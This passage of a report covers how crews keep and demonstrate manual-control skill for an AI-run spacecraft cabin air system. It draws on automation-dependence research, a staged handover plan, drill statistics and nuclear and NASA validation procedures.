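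The slides recommend that procedures define a valid starting state, such as by opening the smoke detector procedure with "Confirm that the air loop is in Nominal1". They also recommend separating actions from checks and avoiding ambiguous labels. When the team inserted plausible mistakes, such as skipping one command in a list that turns off monitoring, one of the two crew display systems was more tolerant than the other. None of this involved real operators, and the simplified model provided little information about fan settings that had never occurred in the telemetry.

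Moddemann and colleagues describe a past case in which somebody switched on a redundant fan by mistake, creating so much suction that loose objects clogged the protective grid. People, or an AI, may respond to weak airflow by running the fans harder, which would have made this clog worse. A response sheet for the caution should tell the crew to check for an extra fan first.

### ACAWS, from symptom to procedure

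NASA's ACAWS (Advanced Caution and Warning System) tries to take the crew from a set of symptoms to the right procedure. Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, in *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, describe how it works:

1. One program learns from normal data which combinations of readings usually occur together, and scores how far the present readings are from the nearest of them.
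2. Another compares the pattern of passed and failed checks with a table of the patterns that known faults would produce.
3. If several faults fit, it asks the operator to make an observation that can separate them.
4. A third program works out which other equipment the fault affects.
5. The screen shows the diagnosis and its effects, and a linked display opens the recommended procedure.

For the cabin, the table in step 2 might look like this:

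| Possible fault | Carbon dioxide high | Airflow low | Fan drawing current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed power port | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocked intake grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full filter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wall sensor reading high | Yes | No | Yes |

If the readings are "yes, no, yes", either the filter is full or the sensor is wrong, and the operator can't tell which from anything else on the screen. ACAWS calls such a set of possible causes an ambiguity group. A reading from the handheld meter would show which cause is correct.

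Step 4 separates failed equipment from equipment that has only lost something it needs. If the power port has failed, the fan will run again once it gets power from another port, and replacing the fan would waste a spare. The distinction also helps while the diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose the fault is in either port 3 or the converter that supplies ports 3 and 4. The fan on port 3 has no power in either case, so the crew can work on restoring its power while they find out whether port 4 is also affected.

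The anomaly scores in step 1 need more caution because they measure how unusual the readings are. Readings can be unusual during normal operation, such as when five people exercise at once. And if engineers train the program on a month in which the oxygen sensor had already drifted, the drifted readings will score as normal.

NASA tested ACAWS three times in a ground-based habitat, planting faults in the habitat's power system. In September 2011, with the habitat in the Arizona desert, three flight controllers in Houston rated the tool very favourably. In June 2012, a crew member said that ACAWS had identified the right procedure and that the crew had finished it before ground controllers confirmed the choice. A flight controller said that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur".

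In September 2012, four people lived in the habitat for ten days with a simulated communication delay. ACAWS diagnosed failures in any of four power ports. Other software then guided the crew through the reconfiguration, carried it out after they confirmed, or carried it out and told them afterward. In the scenario, the crew had to restore the oxygen and carbon dioxide sensors within ten minutes.

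These tests make it plausible that such a tool can reduce a crew's dependence on the ground. They don't show how much faster or more accurate people are with it, since Colombano and colleagues report no response times or error rates. The team also planted faults only in the small part of the power system it had chosen to model, which favours the tool. The controller's comment can also be read as a concern, because if the crew and the ground both follow ACAWS, they will agree even when it is wrong, and the ground will no longer provide an independent check.

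A diagnostic tool also needs maintenance. Flight controllers wrote the diagnostic rules for CRANS, an earlier space station program, and found it hard to keep them current as the station changed. ACAWS uses a model of the system to reduce that work, but somebody still has to update the model whenever an AI changes the control logic. ACAWS also lets operators simulate a fault and see its effects. NASA intended this partly for training, and it would also be a good way to find outdated parts of the model.

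### Learning to detect faults from Columbus data

Moddemann and colleagues have tried to automate the first steps on real life-support data. They trained a neural network on two years of readings from Columbus, leaving out the periods that experts had marked as anomalies. The network compresses each set of readings into a few numbers, then reconstructs the readings from them. The reconstructions are accurate for conditions common in the training data and poor for unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests a fault.

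The error is noisy, and an alarm on every jump would bring back the problem of false alarms, so Moddemann and colleagues looked at its average over five minutes. In the period they plotted, the longest anomaly stood out and a simple threshold would have caught it. Many of the very short ones disappeared in the average, although their individual readings had large errors. For example, if the error jumps to 10 for one minute and is zero for the other four, the average is only 2. An error of 4 that lasts all five minutes averages 4, so a threshold of 3 catches the smaller but longer disturbance and misses the spike.

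This trade might suit the cabin's slow carbon dioxide loop, but it would not suit a relay that fails for ten seconds and recovers. An owner could use averaged scores for slow faults and keep fixed limits on anything that can become dangerous within minutes.

The network also can't reliably identify which signals are mainly responsible for an anomaly, and the diagnosis program needs that information. The program uses a map of causes and effects drawn up by experts, and a logic solver that searches for the smallest set of faulty components that could explain the symptoms. Moddemann and colleagues tried it on one simulated fault in the ventilation between modules, where it needed two passes to narrow down the candidates. The network and the diagnosis program worked separately on limited examples, but nobody had yet shown that a real anomaly could lead automatically to the right diagnosis. The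 researchers report no test with operators.

Such a test would not be hard to design. Half the operators could get the ordinary alarm list and the other half the AI's diagnosis, and the test would measure how many in each group take the right action before the deadline. Both groups would face the same planted faults, including some that the AI misdiagnoses, because a tool that finds the cause in seconds is of little value if operators follow it just as quickly when it is wrong.

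Moddemann and colleagues hope that automated detection and diagnosis could let control centres replace round-the-clock shifts with office hours and on-call staff, saving about 75% of the cost. If the software then missed a short anomaly at night, nobody would learn of it until morning. An engineer called in for a fault it did catch would have watched the system for only 40 of the week's 168 hours.

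## Keeping the skill to operate by hand

Operators who only monitor an automated plant get no practice in running it. When the automation fails, they have to do a job by hand that they may not have done for months. How well they do it is called return-to-manual performance. A crew that has permanently lost its AI needs the same skills whenever a fallback mode also fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

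*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, explains why automation makes this job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automation and take over when it can't cope. Operators used to get their practice from routine operation, which is now automated. But a takeover usually happens because something is already wrong with the plant, so the operator has to take unusual actions, which call for more skill and a lighter workload than average. The operator on duty is likely to be less skilled than before, and the fault adds to their workload.

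An experienced operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the temperature swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that experts who stop practising become inexperienced again, mainly because they lose their sense of how far to move a control and when. In the cabin, an operator who is out of practice might open the cooling valve too far and see the temperature fall below 19.5 °C. They then can't tell whether the valve is sticking or they misjudged the adjustment, and each correction adds to their work.

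Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace practice, because people won't understand or remember much of a theory they never apply.

The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand for years. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes automated systems monitored by these former manual operators as "riding on their skills", which later operators can't be expected to have. A plant's early safety record may therefore be better than its later one, because the early record reflects training that the plant no longer provides. Infrastructure that an AI built and ran from the start would not have even one generation of experienced manual operators.

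Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the most investment in training. Her paper is a short argument based on earlier research and examples. It doesn't measure how quickly skills fade or how often takeovers fail because operators are out of practice.

### Four problems that need different remedies

A crew member can send the wrong command to a valve for several reasons, and more practice fixes only some of them:

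| Problem | Example in the cabin | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill decay | Someone who used to hold carbon dioxide steady by hand now overshoots | Regular practice |
| Skill never acquired | Someone has only ever watched the AI control it | Full training, including time running the cabin by hand |
| Loss of current awareness | A skilled person doesn't know that filter B is halfway through cleaning | A briefing, a clear display of the plant's state, and time to study it |
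| Over-reliance | Someone has the skill and the readings but accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis | Experience of the AI being wrong, and separate instruments |

An owner can tell these apart with simple comparisons. If a crew member does well after a full briefing, the problem was a lack of awareness. If they do better with the AI's advice switched off, they were relying on it too much. Only someone who once performed better can have lost a skill, so the owner needs a record of how each person did at the end of training. The developers described earlier, who learned a programming library with AI help and then scored lower on a quiz about it, probably never acquired the skill.

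Operators need time to build awareness of what a process is doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it. A crew with 15 hours to deal with rising carbon dioxide has time for this, but one with nine minutes to deal with a leak needs a drill it can follow without that preparation.

Monitoring and logging don't work well as ways to keep operators aware of the process. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking operators to predict the next hour's readings would probably work better, since they have to think about the process to do that.

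### Eight months without practice

In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell tested how well people remember how to run a simulated spacecraft cabin. Their simulator was an earlier version of the one in which Zhang and colleagues' volunteers controlled the air by hand. The 25 participants, nearly all of them science and engineering students, had about six hours of training and then a one-hour test. Eight months later, 17 of them took the same test again without having practised since.

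Thirteen of the original participants learned fixed procedures. Their instructor told them to follow a fault-finding guide and did not explain how the cabin's subsystems affect one another. The other 12 learned system principles. Their instructor kept asking them to predict the symptoms of a fault and explain what they saw. Both groups practised the same faults and could use the guide during the tests.

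The hardest test faults disabled the control panel for one of the cabin's quantities and ruled out repairs. If the cooler failed along with the temperature panel, for instance, participants had to work out that letting in liquid nitrogen would also cool the cabin. The results show how much of the time the cabin's five quantities were outside their safe limits:

| Type of fault | After training | Eight months later |
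| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised in training | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| New, but of a familiar kind | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Failed control panel | 12.8% | 6.2% |

Overall, people did better after eight months, which nobody had predicted. Almost all of the improvement came from the panel failures, probably because the researchers had questioned participants about those faults after the first test. The researchers didn't reveal the solutions, but participants may have kept thinking about the faults, or at least learned that they were manageable. When they returned, participants intervened nearly twice as often. The practised faults are therefore a better measure of how much people forgot. Errors on these doubled, though from a very low level.

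The two kinds of training differed most in how quickly people diagnosed faults after the break. Those who had learned procedures took 131 seconds, up from 92, while those who had learned principles took 113, up from 109. Accuracy did not change significantly in either group. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the procedure group may have needed the extra time to consult the guide. An extra 39 seconds matters little when carbon dioxide is rising slowly, but it would use up 7% of the nine minutes in the leak example.

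Most of the experiment's effects were small, less than half a standard deviation. The largest the researchers highlight were a rise in knowledge of the system (0.56 standard deviations) and a fall in how often people opened the maintenance screen (0.58). With 17 people, the experiment had only a 12% to 52% chance of detecting a real effect, depending on the comparison. The results make a total loss of skill after eight months unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss.

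These results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected manual control skills to deteriorate. Sauer and colleagues cite earlier research in which continuous control skills lasted well and step-by-step procedures faded. The disagreement may come from the equipment, since the simulator requires mouse clicks rather than the fine timing Bainbridge had in mind. Operators who watch an AI run their plant every day would keep some knowledge fresh but would also get used to leaving the work to the AI. This experiment can't show which effect matters more, because the participants spent the eight months away from the simulator.

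*Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (Sauer, 1997) reports this experiment and five others with the simulator, including three field studies with space crews in large mission simulations. Sleep loss, noise and isolation rarely affected how well people controlled the air, but they did affect side tasks and how people gathered information. An owner who checks only whether the air stayed in range could therefore miss early signs that a crew is struggling.

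### Losing an automated aid

Two experiments with later versions of the simulator examined what happens when people lose automation they have been using, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of help with faults. At the low level, operators had a computerised fault-finding guide. At the medium level, an expert system diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The help failed completely in 10% of trials. When it failed, operators' fault identification slowed more at the medium level than at the high level, although the researchers had expected the high level to leave people worst prepared. Operators at the high level did not have to carry out recoveries themselves, and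 they used the time to examine the fault.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students and tested them the next day in five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, 14 students still worked by hand, and three groups of 14 had an aid. One group's aid only diagnosed faults, another's also listed the actions to take, and the third's carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them.

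While the aids were available, correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100%, compared with 91% in the manual group. People whose aid also carried out the actions identified faults fastest, in 21 seconds instead of 28, and oxygen spent the least time out of range in their group.

In the last block, without the aids, all three groups still diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start, but they differed in how well they controlled the oxygen. Participants who had carried out the actions themselves had improved considerably since the first block, while those whose aid had acted for them had become slightly worse. This difference was statistically significant after the researchers combined the two groups that had acted by hand. Based on a calculation from the published figures, it accounts for about a tenth of the variation that other factors don't explain. Manzey and colleagues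 call the evidence weak.

The two results are probably compatible, because Lorenz and colleagues measured how quickly people found the fault, while Manzey and colleagues found the loss in oxygen control. An aid that carries out recoveries gives people more time to look at the plant but takes away their practice in stabilising it. Manzey and colleagues also point out that the veto in the 2002 experiment came with a fixed waiting period, which gave people at the high level time to check each diagnosis. Strong practice effects also make that experiment harder to interpret.

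A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including both research groups' work, ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much they automated and correlated that ranking with people's performance. More automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when people had to return to manual control (−0.34). The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

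The negative figure is less certain than the positive one because only nine of the experiments measured return to manual control, and two of the most negative results came from Manzey's laboratory. Without those two, the average would be about −0.17. Jamieson and Skraaning call the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

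### Following the aid when it is wrong

Manzey and colleagues also tested over-reliance. Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned participants that this could happen and told them to check every diagnosis, yet 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong one. In the manual group, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly.

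Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so most of them had not stopped checking. Participants who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues think that some of those who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. A crew required to open three gauges before accepting a diagnosis may therefore open all three without really checking it. Requiring the crew to write down their own diagnosis from the gauges alone, before they see the AI's, would help.

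Another experiment, with 88 students, examined how trust in the aid develops. The aid gave some students 5 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one and gave others 20. Half the students had also seen it fail at the beginning. A failure affected the students more than a run of correct diagnoses did. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training were less likely to check it properly.

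Experienced professionals make the same mistake. Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. When an aid misidentified where the ice was, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the aid was wrong. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do.

The same Berlin laboratory tested 32 students, once during the day and once after more than 20 hours awake. Unexpectedly, seven of the 16 given a wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with only one of the 16 given one at night. Tired participants took longer to check each diagnosis and looked at more of the necessary readings, perhaps because they knew they were prone to mistakes. But when they had to return to manual control, those who had used the most highly automated aid did considerably worse at night than during the day.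 A tired crew may therefore check the AI's diagnoses well but still struggle to operate by hand. The experiment didn't test people who had just been woken from deep sleep by an alarm.

### How far the simulator results carry over

These experiments are unusually close to the cabin air system, since participants controlled the same gases and repaired the same kinds of valves. Their main weakness is that Manzey's participants used an aid for only two hours, while an operator might use one for ten years. The participants were also still learning when they got the aid. The apparent loss of skill in the last block mostly reflects practice they missed while others were improving, so it is better evidence about skills people never acquire than about an expert's decline.

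The faults were also unrealistically frequent and familiar. Six faults in 40 minutes keep anyone alert, whereas a real crew might go six months without one. In Manzey's simulator only nine faults were possible, and participants had trained on all of them. Sauer and colleagues greatly sped up the cabin's processes to fit the tests into an hour. A real crew would have more time to think but would have to notice much slower changes.

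Students may learn a simulator faster than working operators, and no one's safety depended on the simulated cabin's air. Working operators have years of knowledge about their plant, colleagues to consult and more reason to be careful. These differences could push the results either way, so the percentages are not a sound basis for estimating the chance of an accident at a real plant. An AI that both builds and runs a system might also rewrite its control logic while people are using it, which none of the aids did.

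The direction of some results seems safer to rely on. People get better at tasks they carry out themselves. They often accept a wrong diagnosis from an aid that has been right until then, and they become more careful after seeing it fail. These findings fit Bainbridge's argument and come from several experiments, though many of the experiments used versions of the same simulator.

### A practice plan for the cabin

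Practice time should go first to tasks that are urgent, rare and impossible to leave to a simpler controller. For each member of a crew of four, a plan might look like this:

| Task | How to practise | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and isolate a pressure leak | Closing the real hatches while a simulator supplies the gauge readings | 15 minutes every two weeks |
| Hold carbon dioxide in range by hand | In the real cabin, with the other loops automatic | Half an hour a week |
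| Diagnose faults, with and without the AI's advice | On a simulator, with some new faults and some wrong advice | One hour a month |
| Restart from a full shutdown, or set up the fallback mode | On a spare rig, using the written procedure | Two hours every three months |

This takes about an hour a week. The intervals between sessions are a starting guess, because Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift but gives no measurements, and Sauer and colleagues tested only one interval. Sauer's participants had three minutes to warm up, but a crew facing a real fault won't get a warm-up, so the owner should time each person's first attempt in every session. If first attempts get slower from one session to the next, the interval is too long. If they stay well within the deadline for half a year, the crew can practise that task less often.

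The leak comes first because nobody will have time to read instructions during one. For fast faults like this, Bainbridge recommends practising the response on a simulator that closely matches the real system until it needs little thought. For slow faults, she thinks a very simple simulator can teach how the process behaves. Pictures of the control panel are enough only if people can recognise the fault from steady readings. People recognise a slowly clogging filter from a trend, so the simulator for that fault has to show readings changing over time and run the current control logic.

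Sauer and colleagues compared teaching crews principles with teaching them procedures, and neither was clearly better. People taught principles knew more and kept their diagnostic speed. Their cabin was out of range slightly less often (3.7% of the time compared with 4.6%), but that difference could be chance. They also tended to put more loops under manual control than they could manage, possibly because they were overconfident. Earlier research on new faults, which Sauer and colleagues review, is also mixed.

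Teaching the principles first and then adding fixed procedures for anything urgent makes sense. The crew should learn why adding oxygen raises the pressure, and predict the effect before opening the valve. For a leak, they should follow the drill without debating it. They also need a limit on how much they take over at once. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers did better controlling two quantities by hand than all four, so a limit of two seems reasonable until a crew shows it can handle more.

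Procedures can't cover every fault. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. Operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can practise general methods on faults they haven't seen, such as checking whether two instruments agree, working out what else must be true if a reading is right, and changing one thing at a time.

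Crews should encounter deliberately wrong AI advice only on the simulator. Bainbridge warns that making a working system fail more often on purpose would destroy the operators' trust in it. The AI's advice in these sessions should be right most of the time, as it presumably is in the cabin. If it were wrong in every session, the crew would learn to ignore it during practice.

This plan maintains existing skills, so new crew members need more. They should run each loop by hand before they see the AI do it, first on the simulator and then in the cabin. After that, on some days the AI could diagnose faults and leave the recovery to them, since the people in Manzey's experiment who acted for themselves kept improving. This is slower than letting the AI do everything, but it gives the crew practice during work they have to do anyway.

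### What manual practice costs

Owners can reasonably object that they bought the AI because it runs the plant better than people do. Every hour of manual control gives up some of that benefit and creates more chances for mistakes. Sauer and colleagues agree that manual control demands more attention and raises the risk of error, and they note that people who don't understand how the subsystems interact can cause disturbances themselves.

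Practice usually reduces efficiency only slightly because it takes up so little of the year. If a Google data centre went back to its fixed rules for one eight-hour shift a month, it would use only about 0.5% more cooling energy that month, even at the 43% penalty estimated earlier. The shift would also test the fallback.

Live practice can itself cause accidents, so it has to be very safe when real takeovers are rare. As an invented example, suppose the cabin's crew have to take over by hand once every five years, and practice cuts their chance of a disastrous mistake from 20% to 10%. Practice then prevents an average of one disaster every 50 years. If four people each practise in the real cabin once a week, they hold 208 sessions a year. To do more good than harm, each session must have less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident.

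Holding carbon dioxide in range by hand can probably meet that standard. If someone switched the remover off by mistake for the whole half hour, the level would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.445%. The interlocks stay active, a colleague watches a handheld meter, and the automatic controller takes over again if the level reaches 0.6%. Letting air out of the cabin to practise for a leak would clearly fail the standard, so that drill has to use simulated gauge readings. Nobody should practise on the real system while another fault is open or when they are short of sleep.

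Some tasks aren't worth practising. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to shut down. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she thinks a reliable automatic response is essential, and that the process shouldn't be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Time spent rehearsing a task that is too fast for people would be better spent testing the equipment that has to do it.

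A ban on manual control may not stop operators from using it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She doesn't say what happened there. Operators who want to use their skills, or who doubt that they still have them, are safer taking manual control at an agreed time, with the interlocks on and somebody watching.

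## Deciding when operators are ready

Practice maintains a crew's skills, but the owner still has to decide whether those skills are good enough to switch the AI off. Readiness here means that the individual operators have shown, on the current version of the system and without the AI's help, that they can do the tasks they will face in the time available. Manuals and completed courses make this more likely, but they show only what instruction the crew received.

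Readiness applies to particular people and a particular version of the system, so it lapses when either changes. It also depends on the task. A crew that can run the cabin overnight until the AI restarts may be far from ready to run it permanently without the AI.

### A transfer in five stages

An owner can hand over the cabin air system in stages, with operators taking on more risk only after they have handled less. The pass marks below are invented starting values for that system, and another plant would need its own.

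| Stage | What the crew do | To pass | Return to the previous stage if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Predict | Write down the AI's next command, and the reason for it, before it appears | 54 of 60 right, half of them close to a limit, with every interlock right | There is no earlier stage, so go back to training |
| 2. Simulate | Run the whole cabin on a simulator without the AI | 59 drills in a row that end safely before the deadline | A failure shows that someone misunderstands the control logic |
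| 3. Run one subsystem | Run carbon dioxide removal in the real cabin for two weeks while the AI runs the rest | In range 99% of the time, and the crew trip no interlocks | The level passes 1%, or the AI has to step in |
| 4. Run everything | Run the cabin for 30 days with the AI's computer switched off | All four quantities in range 98% of the time, and the crew meet the deadline for every fault | Anyone has to switch the AI back on |
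| 5. Make and reverse a change | Adapt the program for a fifth person, run it for a day, then restore the old version | The program passes tests the crew have not seen, every interlock works, and the restored version matches the original | An interlock fails, or the old version does not come back intact |

While the AI is still in charge, the crew can try to predict its actions without putting anyone at risk. When a prediction doesn't match what the AI does, the crew aren't always the ones who are wrong. If they expect the fan to speed up and the AI leaves it alone, the AI may have allowed for the end of an exercise session, or it may have made a mistake. Someone should find out which while the AI is still available to question.

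While the crew run only one subsystem, the cabin is in a temporary state. John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes a similar problem in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the record of a Nuclear Energy Agency workshop. A plant that modernises over several shutdowns runs in a temporary configuration between them, and he thinks this will often mean testing in phases. In the cabin, the danger is that the AI makes the crew look more capable than they are. If they let carbon dioxide build up near the bunks, the AI might run the circulation fans harder and hide the mistake. The owner should lock the fans' settings for those two weeks.

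The crew should run everything with the AI's computer completely switched off. If they only remove the AI's permission to send commands, the screens may still show sensor readings that the AI has corrected. They can use the local control loops and any fallback mode that doesn't need the AI. A thirty-day test should include several filter cleanings and a calibration, but it is too short to reveal a sensor that drifts over six months. The crew should have a refuge, such as a docked ship, before they start.

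Releasing an extra kilogram of carbon dioxide a day can stand in for a fifth person, because it has most of the same effect on the remover. The crew then have to reverse the change, restoring the setpoints, timers and sensor corrections as well as the program file, because they can't safely try a new version unless they can get back to a working one.

A crew that fails a late stage of the transfer needn't start over. If nobody could calibrate the oxygen sensor during the 30 days, the crew can practise calibration and repeat that stage. After a program update, the crew should repeat the drills for the functions it changed. A new crew member should do at least the predictions and the simulator drills.

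### How much a run of successful drills proves

Fifty-nine drills may sound excessive. Suppose a crew have the same chance p of failing each drill, and the drills are independent. The chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

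A crew who fail one real fault in seven could therefore pass 20 drills by luck. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Drills without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The test is also hard for good crews to pass. A crew that fails only 1% of drills has a 55% chance of passing all 59. A test of 93 drills that allows one failure gives the owner the same assurance, and this crew would pass it 76% of the time. But the owner has to choose between the tests beforehand, because allowing a failure after seeing one weakens the test.

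Allowing retakes makes a pass weaker evidence that a crew is ready. If passing means completing 20 drills without a failure, a crew that fails 14% of drills has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The record should therefore include every attempt, and the crew should train between attempts and face new faults in the next one.

Drills on similar faults also provide less evidence than the formula implies. For example, 60 drills might consist of 20 faults, each run three times, perhaps with only a small change to the script, such as a different valve number. If the results for the same fault have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 drills provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate is nearly 10%.

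Whether a 5% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the crew will have to act. If a leak needs their intervention once every 20 years and they fail 5% of the time, they will lose the cabin about once in 400 years. An owner who finds that too often would need 299 drills without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and would probably do better to fit hatches that close automatically. Fifty-nine leak drills at 15 minutes each take about 15 hours, but a single drill for a carbon dioxide fault can take most of a day. Running the simulator faster than real time shortens the drill but makes the fault easier to notice.

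### Unannounced faults and unfamiliar people

An announced drill doesn't measure detection time, which is part of the inequality given earlier. If the instructor says that the carbon dioxide remover has just failed, the crew start work at once. In a real failure, the cabin's carbon dioxide reading would stay in its target range for about two hours. To measure detection, instructors have to introduce the fault without warning, sometimes late in a dull shift. Some sessions should contain no fault at all. Otherwise, the crew learn to expect a fault every time, and instructors can't find out whether the crew would interfere with a healthy system.

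Surprise drills in the real cabin need more care. A safety observer who knows the plan can send false readings to the displays, monitor the actual air with a separate meter, and be ready to stop the drill immediately. Nobody should disable a real remover without warning just to make a drill convincing.

People who built or documented the system are also poor test subjects, because they can fill gaps in the manual from memory. If the manual omits the step that resets a fan, its author will reset the fan anyway and not notice the omission. The drill then succeeds, but the crew who arrive next year get stuck. The document-only cold starts described earlier use newcomers for this reason.

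The owner can't bring in a new crew of four for every test, so it has to test two groups. The people who will run the cabin must pass the stages, however well they already know the system. A separate group who had no part in building or documenting the system should also pass the simulator drills after normal training, to show that successors could learn the job.

### Validating a nuclear control room

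The most developed procedure for testing people and equipment together comes from nuclear power. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, sets out what US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff look for when they review a new or modified control room. Its main test, integrated system validation, checks whether operators, procedures, hardware and software work safely as a whole.

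Plant owners are supposed to carry it out like this, according to the NRC:

1. A team with no responsibility for the design runs the tests on a simulator that closely matches the control room, including its noise, lighting and delays.
2. Representative operators train until their performance stops improving, without rehearsing the test scenarios. The owner may not use members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked for being good.
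3. Different people try out the test first, to expose problems in the test itself.
4. Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. The scenarios include tired operators, sudden bursts of work after quiet periods, and taking manual control from automation. They must not lean towards "textbook" accidents or easy successes.
5. The team compares the results with criteria chosen beforehand. Pass/fail measures decide whether the design is acceptable, and diagnostic measures, such as workload, help explain what went wrong.
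6. The team allows a margin for real performance being more variable than test performance. The owner must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before accepting the design.

Most of this would carry over to the cabin, but the criteria are harder to set. The NRC accepts criteria from engineering requirements, an existing system, a group of predecessors or expert judgement. An AI-built cabin may have no predecessor that people ran, and if the crew had to match the AI, people who would keep everyone safe could still fail. Limits derived from the air, such as the time until carbon dioxide reaches 2%, are a better basis.

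The procedure also doesn't test everything a handover requires. It uses representative crews to validate a design, so it doesn't certify a particular crew, and passing it doesn't show that operators can rewrite the control program. O'Hara notes that its objectives do not specifically address maintenance. He also says the industry wants more guidance on problems including how many scenarios to run and which pass criteria to choose. NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, the methodology behind the test, does make statistical validity one of its four requirements, along with a faithful representation of the system, suitable performance measures and sound test design.

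### NASA's habitat test

*Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes several days of NASA trials at Johnson Space Center of software for an uncrewed spacecraft habitat. The trials used real computers and power equipment with a simulated habitat. The software had to share power among 13 pieces of equipment in eight scenarios, which included failed computers, corrupted messages, a lost battery and a fault in life support. It did what the team wanted in all eight.

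The battery scenario would make a good drill for operators. The habitat enters an eclipse, 55 minutes without sunlight, and loses one of its two batteries five minutes later. The remaining battery can safely supply 1.134 kWh. The software turns off the three pieces of equipment with the lowest priority, but the rest would still use 1.198 kWh over a full 55 minutes. An experiment rack with a freezer is next on the list. It draws 0.2 kW and can stay off for at most 30 minutes, which would bring the total down to 1.098 kWh. On these figures, an operator doing the same by hand would have to leave the rack off for 20 to 30 minutes.

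The software turned off an oxygen generator fan, a cabin air fan and the atmosphere monitor. That makes sense in an empty habitat but could be dangerous with people aboard. An arriving crew who inherited this priority list would have to change it before the next power fault, and they might not think to check it.

Eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real faults, which they weren't, because the team chose them. Aaseng and colleagues acknowledge that their fault coverage was incomplete. They modelled 152 power faults but only five life-support faults, for lack of data. The readings for the life-support reactor that processes carbon dioxide were recorded. Recordings are adequate for testing whether software detects a fault, but an operator couldn't practise on them because the readings don't change when someone moves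 a valve.

| | NUREG-0711 validation | NASA's habitat test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is under test | Operators, procedures and equipment together | Software that runs an empty habitat |
| Who responds to faults | Representative crews | The software |
| Plant | A high-fidelity simulator | Real computers and power equipment, with simulated loads and recorded data |
| Main gap for a handover | Repairing equipment and changing the program | Whether people could take over at all |

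The two tests would work well in sequence. A test like NASA's can show that the fallback automation responds correctly, and one like the NRC's can then show whether people can run the cabin with it.

### What the rules require

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published guidance with other US agencies and partners from five more countries on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It is the official text that comes closest to the subject of a handover. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cost staff the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommend training people to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. They want owners to:

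- set thresholds for going back to a system without AI, for example when its output falls below a performance or safety limit;
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident procedures;
- make sure that AI-run processes can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- negotiate control over when AI features are on or off, and ask whether the product works without a constant connection to its supplier.

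The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. When an AI updates control logic, they recommend points at which a person must intervene. All of this guidance is voluntary, and it includes no pass marks or drill intervals.

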